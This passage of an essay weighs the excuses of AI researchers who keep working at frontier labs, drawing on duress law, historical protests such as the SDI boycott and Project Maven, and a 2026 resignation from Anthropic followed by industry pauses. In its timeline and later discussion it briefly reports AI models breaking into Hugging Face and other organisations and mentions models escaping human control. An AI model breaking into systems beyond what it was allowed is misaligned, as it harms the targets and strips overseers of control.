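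These experiments can't show whether the excuse is a good one. A participant who is certain that another member of her group will take the money can't save the mice. She could take the €10 and give it to an animal shelter, and a consequentialist would say that those who refused the money had wasted it. Someone who agrees with Kutz would say that only those who refused had avoided taking part in a wrong. Both could accept all the experimental results. The experimenters could even have used a version of the excuse themselves, because their mice came from a surplus that laboratories would otherwise have gassed. By offering to kill some of the mice, they saved many, though participants learned this only afterwards.

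### What counts as duress

Criminal law accepts duress as a defence only in narrow circumstances. The Model Penal Code (1962), which has influenced many American states, requires that someone used or threatened unlawful force that "a person of reasonable firmness" would have been unable to resist. It denies the defence to people who recklessly put themselves where such threats were likely. Courts also often ask whether the defendant could reasonably have escaped, and they traditionally reject duress as a defence to murder.

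No AI researcher who stays for the money comes near this standard. Moral judgment can be more lenient, since losing a home or a child's medical care may be as frightening as a beating. A fair moral test would be whether we could reasonably expect a decent person of ordinary courage to refuse, given what she would lose and what harm she would be helping to do.

We should also consider what Ruth's refusal would achieve. If she could delay a dangerous model by a year, we might expect her to risk her visa. It would be much harsher to expect this if the model would come out on the same day anyway. So being replaceable can strengthen an excuse of duress, even though it is a weak excuse by itself. But it can only strengthen an existing excuse, and a researcher who would lose only a bonus has very little excuse to strengthen.

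### What leaving costs

Students were weighing the attractions of a job at a large technology company before ChatGPT existed. Princeton's *Do you sell out to big tech* (2021), a presentation for students, includes among them high pay, shares, health insurance, visa sponsorship and the thought that someone less socially minded might otherwise take the job.

Some of these attractions are better excuses than others. Philosophers usually distinguish threats from offers. A threat would leave a person worse off than she should expect to be, while an offer is something she can decline and be no worse off than before. A million-dollar salary is an offer, so nobody has coerced a person who can't bring herself to turn it down, though she may be weak.

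Shares that haven't vested, which the employee doesn't fully own yet, are also closer to an offer. Anthropic's staff must stay six months before their first shares vest, according to Axios. Coxon left before then but still owned shares in OpenAI. Shares usually vest in instalments over several years, so a researcher who plans to leave after the next instalment will soon have another to wait for.

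A visa can be a much better excuse. Workers on the American H-1B visa generally have up to 60 days after their job ends to find another sponsor, change their status or leave the country. Having to leave could be a disaster for someone with a child at school or a family member in treatment. But this excuse weakens with time. A skilled AI researcher can look for a sponsor outside frontier AI while she still has her job. If she hasn't tried after two years, the visa is no longer the main reason she stays.

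OpenAI's former non-disparagement agreements did involve a real threat, because departing staff could lose vested shares unless they promised not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked there on governance, refused to sign when he left in 2024. The New York Times reported that year that his shares were worth about $1.7 million and made up most of his wealth. He kept them. A colleague who signed might have a partial excuse for keeping quiet afterwards, but not for the work she did before she left, because the threat applied only to speaking and she could have stopped building by leaving.

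Other consequences of leaving are harder to measure in money. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026) is a Chinese account of a New York Magazine article, published in October 2026, that interviewed eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. One of them compared leaving to giving up a nationality. Kokotajlo recalled a researcher telling him that he was nobody now, and asking who would protect him. Coxon said that staying was a way of coping with feeling powerless, because an insider can at least watch the next model being trained and feel involved.

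Eight people who left may not be representative of the thousands who stayed, but their accounts suggest that something other than fear of poverty keeps most worried researchers in their jobs. By leaving, they would lose colleagues, status, computing power and early knowledge of what is coming. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, wrote when he resigned in February 2026 that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". These pressures make it easier to sympathise with someone who stays, but they don't resemble what Kapitsa risked under Stalin, and a person of ordinary firmness can resist them.

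### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws can make speaking up less risky. A California law in force since January 2026 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to a manager, the state's attorney general or federal authorities. The largest developers must also give these employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. But the law covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which may not include Ruth. It also doesn't protect anyone who goes to a newspaper instead. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill that would protect AI workers more widely.

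Such laws mainly help people who know about a hidden danger, but senior people at frontier developers publicly discuss much of what worries Ruth. Coxon rejects the label "whistleblower" because, as Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* explains, he thinks he revealed no company secrets and only said openly what researchers say in private. Nor do these laws replace the income of someone who resigns because she objects to lawful work. They weaken Ruth's excuse for staying silent about a danger she has discovered, but they hardly change what she would lose if she stopped building.

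### New recruits, senior researchers and founders

Both excuses are usually strongest for junior staff. A new recruit has less money saved, knows less about the company's plans and is easier to replace. Hindustan Times describes Coxon as one of hundreds like him at AI companies. A recruit also has little say in what the company does. When OpenAI employees raised concerns about its military contracts, Sam Altman told them, "You don't get to weigh in on that", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. If a company gives its staff no say in its decisions, it isn't fair to blame them all equally for those decisions, though they can still decide whether to work on what it has chosen to build.

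Both excuses tend to weaken as researchers become more senior. Employers pay senior researchers very well because they are hard to replace, and that pay means they can afford to leave. There are exceptions, such as a brilliant new hire with large debts and a precarious visa. But the head of a pretraining team who has owned valuable shares for years can rarely claim either that she makes no difference or that she can't afford to leave.

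Senior staff can also lack time to reflect. David Robinson, who was responsible for the safety reports on 12 of OpenAI's frontier releases, said after resigning that he and his colleagues had rushed from one release to the next with hardly any time to consider fundamental changes. The lack of time partly excuses the people who had to rush, but it is a poor excuse for whoever set the schedule.

Founders and chief executives have the weakest excuse because they created much of the pressure themselves. They approve the deadlines, the vesting rules and the terms on which people leave. They also chose to enter the race. Alberto, in *The Singularity Paradox*, describes a chain in which people founded OpenAI to stop DeepMind from winning, Anthropic to stop OpenAI, and xAI to stop Anthropic. This history is simplified, but a founder who started a company to win a race can't easily claim that the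 race forced him into it. The legal rule about people who recklessly expose themselves to threats seems fair here too.

Kokotajlo told New York Magazine that AI companies are building up a "moral debt". They gain power by building something they admit is dangerous, and promise to use that power for good later. They can put off keeping that promise as long as a rival keeps going. An engineer who joined last year didn't create the debt, though she may be adding to it.

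A chief executive could also say he is replaceable, since the board or the investors would remove him if he stopped. Some boards might, but when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Company law doesn't force these executives to put profit first either. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects.

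## What refusals and protests have changed

The OpenAI employees who threatened to leave in November 2023 got their chief executive back, but people who want to stop a project have usually found it harder to succeed. Glover thought a refusal could matter even if somebody else did the work, because of its effect on other people. Three protests since the 1980s give some idea of how large that effect can be. The questions for each are who refused, what they wanted, what happened next and whether the work continued elsewhere.

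### Refusing missile defence money

In March 1983 President Reagan announced a plan to shield the United States from Soviet nuclear missiles, partly with weapons in space. The plan was officially named the Strategic Defense Initiative, though critics called it Star Wars. In 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began collecting signatures for a pledge not to seek or accept the programme's money. By May 1986 about 6,500 scientists and engineers had signed, including more than half of the professors in the country's 20 leading physics departments.

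The signers argued that no shield could protect the population from a full Soviet attack and that trying to build one would speed up the arms race. They also argued that universities that took the programme's money would lend it their prestige just when it needed votes in Congress. This last argument works even if others could do the signers' technical work, because a senator would have less confidence in the same calculations if they came from an unknown company instead of a famous physicist.

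The work went on despite the boycott. Most of the money went to military contractors and weapons laboratories, and plenty of other academics applied for the few per cent meant for universities. Congress gave Reagan less than he asked for, but annual spending still rose to more than $3.5 billion by the end of the 1980s. The cost added to Congress's doubts, as did a 1987 report by the American Physical Society, which found that scientists would need at least another decade to learn whether the proposed beam weapons could work. The boycott may have added to those doubts too. The government gave up the plan for a shield in space in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. In 2025 President Trump ordered a new shield, the Golden Dome, which would also put weapons in space.

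David Parnas, a software engineer, protested alone. In June 1985 he resigned from a panel that paid him $1,000 a day to advise the Strategic Defense Initiative on computing. Parnas had worked on military software for years and had no objection to weapons. He resigned because he thought nobody could ever trust the missile shield's software, which would have to work the first time in a war that nobody could rehearse. By his account, some people who privately agreed with him stayed because the money would be good for computer science. The panel finished its report without him and concluded that the software was feasible if the system had a looser design. But Parnas published his reasons in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), and officials had to answer them in public, which replacing him on the panel could not undo.

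### Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone video. Google was one of the contractors, but most Google employees learned of the work only in early 2018. That April more than 3,000 of them signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". About 4,000 eventually signed, and about a dozen employees resigned.

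The signers addressed the argument that other companies would do the work if Google didn't. They wrote that the involvement of companies such as Microsoft and Amazon didn't make the work less risky for Google, and that Google couldn't hand its moral responsibility to third parties.

The signers won most of what they asked for. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It also published principles promising not to develop AI for weapons, though it would still work with armed forces in other ways. Fewer than one in twenty employees had signed, but Google was competing hard for AI researchers and could not easily ignore those who had.

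The Pentagon found other contractors. Palantir took over much of the work by the end of 2019, and Amazon and Microsoft also took part. In 2024 Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million for a much larger version of the system, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. There is no public evidence that Google's departure delayed the project for long. By Wisor's reasoning, the protest may even have done some harm, like Talisman's departure from Sudan, since Palantir has never shared the Google employees' scruples. But nobody can say that Google would have used its position to restrain the Pentagon.

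In February 2025 Google removed the ban on weapons from its principles, less than seven years after adopting it. Demis Hassabis and a colleague explained the change by saying that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead it. By then employees had less power over the company. In 2024 Google had dismissed about 50 people after protests against a contract with the Israeli government.

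In 2026 the United States used Maven in its war on Iran. Newsweek reported in November that the system had helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, while Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

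The Google employees who resigned can truthfully say that they didn't build the system that was used in war. That matters a great deal to Solzhenitsyn or Kutz, but someone who judges the protest by its effect on the war will find it hard to identify one.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Coxon was 27 when he resigned on 8 September 2026. He had won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, studied at Cambridge and traded commodities before joining OpenAI in 2023. He worked on pretraining there, as Ruth does. A former colleague told Hindustan Times that Coxon was a "normal researcher" with the usual worries about safety. A friend once tried and failed to talk him out of pretraining, arguing that it could be dangerous for the world. Coxon said he had assumed that governments would coordinate a slowdown if one became necessary.

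Earlier in 2026 he moved to Anthropic because it had a reputation for being more careful, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*. Four months later he wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives".

NDTV quotes most of what Coxon posted. He said that people at Anthropic understood the danger but believed they had to build the technology themselves because nobody else would act responsibly. Coxon replied to this worse-actor argument that a private company has no business starting such a gamble on everyone's behalf, and that anyone who tries to solve alignment at racing speed should first have "extraordinary confidence" that there is no better way. He thought the world might need a temporary ban on making models more capable, and he wasn't hopeful about preventing a global race.

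He ended by asking researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to call for different conditions. He complained that people who expect the race to continue stop asking for anything else, which makes it more likely to continue. He didn't tell researchers to resign.

Coxon accused nobody at Anthropic of misconduct, and Mint reports that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors. He worried about what competitive pressure would do later, and thought people were using an exaggerated fear of OpenAI and China to justify going faster. So his resignation is good evidence of what insiders believe about the danger, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic was hiding anything.

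Coxon told Axios that he had nothing to gain from talking up Anthropic's value because he had given up his shares by leaving so soon. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* contrasts him with earlier critics, who typically left after years in the job, with their shares secure. His sacrifice rules out the most obvious selfish motive, though it doesn't show that he was right. He kept his OpenAI shares, but he had criticised that company just as harshly.

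Nolan points out that Coxon's resignation differed from earlier ones because people still at Anthropic publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and gave his own estimate of the risk of extinction. Samuel Marks added that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that could "nudge" them towards better behaviour. Coxon was young and had been at the company for four months, but his concerns were much harder to dismiss when the head of alignment science shared them and planned to keep working there. Amodei also said that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

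Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Some supporters of faster AI development described the resignation as part of a plot to win regulations that would favour the largest companies. Coxon says he decided on his own to leave, then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice. Researchers at nonprofits quickly spread his posts. Some of those nonprofits have funders with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. The researchers' help explains part of the posts' reach but doesn't affect whether the posts were true.

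### What happened before and after

Coxon's resignation came in the middle of a crowded few months.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face |
| 28 July | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that Claude broke into three organisations |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training |
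| 6 September | OpenAI's chief scientist calls for a coordinated slowdown |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower development, and Sam Altman agrees |
| 28 September | OpenAI halts the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 29 September | Six companies sign an accord at the White House |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a delay of at least six weeks |

In August, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. It then kept its largest planned run on hold but continued with smaller ones. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that its coming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Altman said that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime".

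On 11 September, three days after Coxon's post, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman had told staff he might try to arrange a voluntary pause with rival companies. The next day Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted independent evaluators inside every frontier developer, then common limits on the speed of progress among companies in democratic countries, and finally an agreement that included China. He stressed that pacing did not mean halting. Elon Musk endorsed the essay within hours.

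Neither the US nor the Chinese government was enthusiastic. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly.

The accord that Trump and the companies signed on 29 September was much milder than Amodei's plan. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls worked, bring in an outside auditor, and have a board committee read the reports. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name about ten people to oversee it, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

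Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* points out that the accord created no new regulatory requirements. It has no penalties either, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) adds that nobody had settled who would choose the auditors or what standards they would apply. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a hostile commentary, argues that every signatory already had the internal controls the accord called for, and that the companies had spent September publicly demanding more than they signed. That criticism seems fair, since nothing in the accord would have required anyone to slow down.

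Two months later Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Some of those who had already moved came from pretraining, so a researcher in Ruth's position could change what she worked on without changing employers.

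Amodei also asked Congress for a law that would let the government block the training or release of dangerous models. The Business Times reports that Democratic victories in the midterm elections made a safety law more likely. But at the start of December 2026, no federal law required AI developers to slow down, and every pause so far had been a company's own decision, which it could reverse.

### How much Coxon caused

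Coxon wasn't responsible for everything below his name in the table. OpenAI's August pause came three weeks before he resigned, so he didn't cause it. Others had also raised the idea of a coordinated slowdown before he did. More than a thousand employees asked for the means to achieve one in July, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for one two days before Coxon's post.

It is harder to judge whether Coxon's resignation prompted Amodei's essay, which came four days later. The essay didn't cite Coxon. The reasons Amodei gave were that AI was speeding up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, concluded that the essay wasn't necessarily a direct response to the resignation. Amodei may not have given all his reasons, since a chief executive has an obvious motive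 not to say that a former employee pressured him into acting. But a three-stage plan with a new commitment to outside evaluators probably took more than four days to prepare, though the resignation may well have determined when he published it.

OpenAI also postponed selling its shares to the public. Altman said a listing in 2026 would be unwise, mainly because of safety concerns. Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026) asks whether Coxon stopped the listing or only hastened the announcement of a delay that was coming anyway. The second seems more likely, because Nolan reported the day after the resignation that OpenAI's plans had already slipped towards the following year. Anthropic's listing went ahead in November and raised a record $81 billion.

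The strongest evidence for Coxon's influence is the public attention he attracted. His posts drew more than 125 million views, and within a week politicians who had ignored the subject were arguing about it. Hindustan Times describes him as having lit a match to a pile of worrying developments. Earlier departures had nothing like the same effect. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic with a warning that the world was "in peril", and Entrepreneur reported that Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI the same week over its plans for advertising. In late August Joe Benton, who had been on the same Olympiad team as Coxon, left Anthropic's safety team for the evaluator METR. He later wrote that "we may not survive this".

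The main difference between February and September was what happened in July. After the break-ins, a warning about uncontrollable AI no longer sounded like science fiction, and after the staff statement nobody could say that only a few eccentrics were worried. Those events would have mattered without Coxon, but his resignation is much less likely to have mattered without them.

The replaceability argument can also be applied to people who protest. If Coxon had kept quiet, someone else might have started a public argument a few weeks later. David Robinson, for example, had left OpenAI by early October and called its culture broken. So Coxon may have brought the argument forward by weeks, and perhaps made it larger, because he gave up his shares and his former colleagues agreed with him. If, as Amodei and others believe, critical levels of capability may be close, a few weeks of earlier attention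 could be valuable. But this is a guess, and there is no basis for a confident estimate of Coxon's influence.

His departure had no visible effect on Anthropic's research. As a worker, he seems to have been about as replaceable as the replaceability argument predicts. Nearly all his influence came from what he said and people's willingness to believe it.

### What the pauses show about stopping alone

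OpenAI and Anthropic have disproved the strongest form of a claim that AI companies have often made, that competition leaves a developer no room at all to slow down alone. OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training in August without waiting for anyone, and Anthropic has put off its next model without a promise from any rival. Neither company collapsed. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, according to WPXI. They were recovering from a fall the week before, so investors didn't necessarily welcome the delay, but they clearly didn't treat it as a disaster.

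ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) also notes, in discussing the September proposals, that the leading companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked. Altman conceded as much when he said that OpenAI needn't wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before dealing with safety.

A weaker claim, that a company can't stop everything for long, still stands because neither pause tested it. OpenAI's smaller training runs continued, and Liu (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that Altman still expected to release a new model soon. OpenAI began training a stronger model on 28 August, ten days after announcing the pause. Anthropic released new versions of its best models in the months before its own delay, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei admitted in a footnote that smaller-scale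 work would let the company recover some, though far from all, of the lost time, according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*.

A six-week delay is also shorter than the lead that one American developer may have over the next. If Anthropic was three months ahead and made up two of the six weeks, it would still be about two months ahead. In the model of Armstrong and his co-authors, the leading team in a race uses its lead for safety in this way, and the race continues. A year's delay would be a real test, because the company would probably lose its place.

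Anthropic's own rules give a rough idea of how much rivals affect its safety decisions. Amodei asked Congress to make every developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. In the meantime, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself. If he thinks safety requires the longer wait, the company is willing to do only about a fifth of it alone. The gap may partly reflect practical difficulties, but it looks very much like an effect of competition.

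Outsiders also have trouble telling what a pause is for. Liu quotes people who suspected that "we stopped for safety" might become a respectable explanation for a training run that was going badly. OpenAI was also short of computing power, and in September it stopped accepting new subscribers to its most expensive plan. This doesn't show that the August pause was insincere, but a pause that sets a company back only slightly is weak evidence that it would accept a larger setback. Independent evaluators could help settle such questions, though Mowshowitz argues that the companies have given them less access than they promised.

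### Leaving, or staying and speaking

The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving an organisation "exit" and complaining to it "voice". In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) he argued that if the people who care most about a problem leave first, those who remain complain less and the organisation gets worse. But he also argued that managers listen more carefully to people who might leave. At Google, a dozen resignations would probably have changed nothing without the 4,000 signatures, but the resignations also warned the company that some of the signers might leave too.

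Hirschman noticed that leaving an organisation does not fully free people from its product when that product affects everybody. A customer who dislikes a car can buy another one. Ruth can leave her company, but if its next model escapes human control, she will be in as much danger as if she had stayed. She therefore has a reason to care what the company does after she leaves, and to consider whether she would have more influence over it from inside or outside.

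Some people have had more influence by staying. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because its own researchers raised safety concerns. Nobody outside the company could have raised them in time. As chief scientist, Pachocki could publish his call for a slowdown with authority and also argue for one in meetings. Hubinger and Marks gave Coxon credibility that other people who had left could not have given him.

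But the example also shows why somebody had to leave. Hubinger and Marks were replying to Coxon. They may have held the same views for years and could have published them at any time, but it took a resignation to get them to speak publicly and to make the public listen. A person who leaves can also speak without worrying about the effect on her next project, and nobody can accuse her of still adding to the danger she warns about.

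Departures can influence colleagues slowly. Coxon said he took note when safety researchers left OpenAI, among them Daniel Kokotajlo in 2024, but he did not resign until two years later. In the meantime, it would have been easy to conclude that Kokotajlo's example had changed nothing. Glover expected a refusal to affect other people in this way.

Ruth's choice depends partly on her job. If she designs training runs and nobody asks her opinion, she makes the model more capable every day and would lose little influence by leaving. If her objections can delay a release, she should be slower to leave. She could also ask to move to safety work, or follow Benton to an organisation that examines AI companies from outside. Whatever she chooses, she will probably do better to act with other people. Parnas, Coxon and some Google employees all gave up their jobs, but the resignations that influenced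 a company were those supported by colleagues.

She can also speak first and leave later, whereas someone who has resigned can't easily go back and try persuasion. The danger is that she never leaves. Hirschman was writing soon after the escalation of the Vietnam War, when officials who opposed it stayed in President Johnson's government and hardly anyone resigned in public. He observed that the worse a policy becomes, the more easily an insider can believe he is needed to stop it from getting even worse. Meanwhile his colleagues grow used to him. They let him object, feel reassured that somebody has, and carry on, because everyone knows he won't leave.
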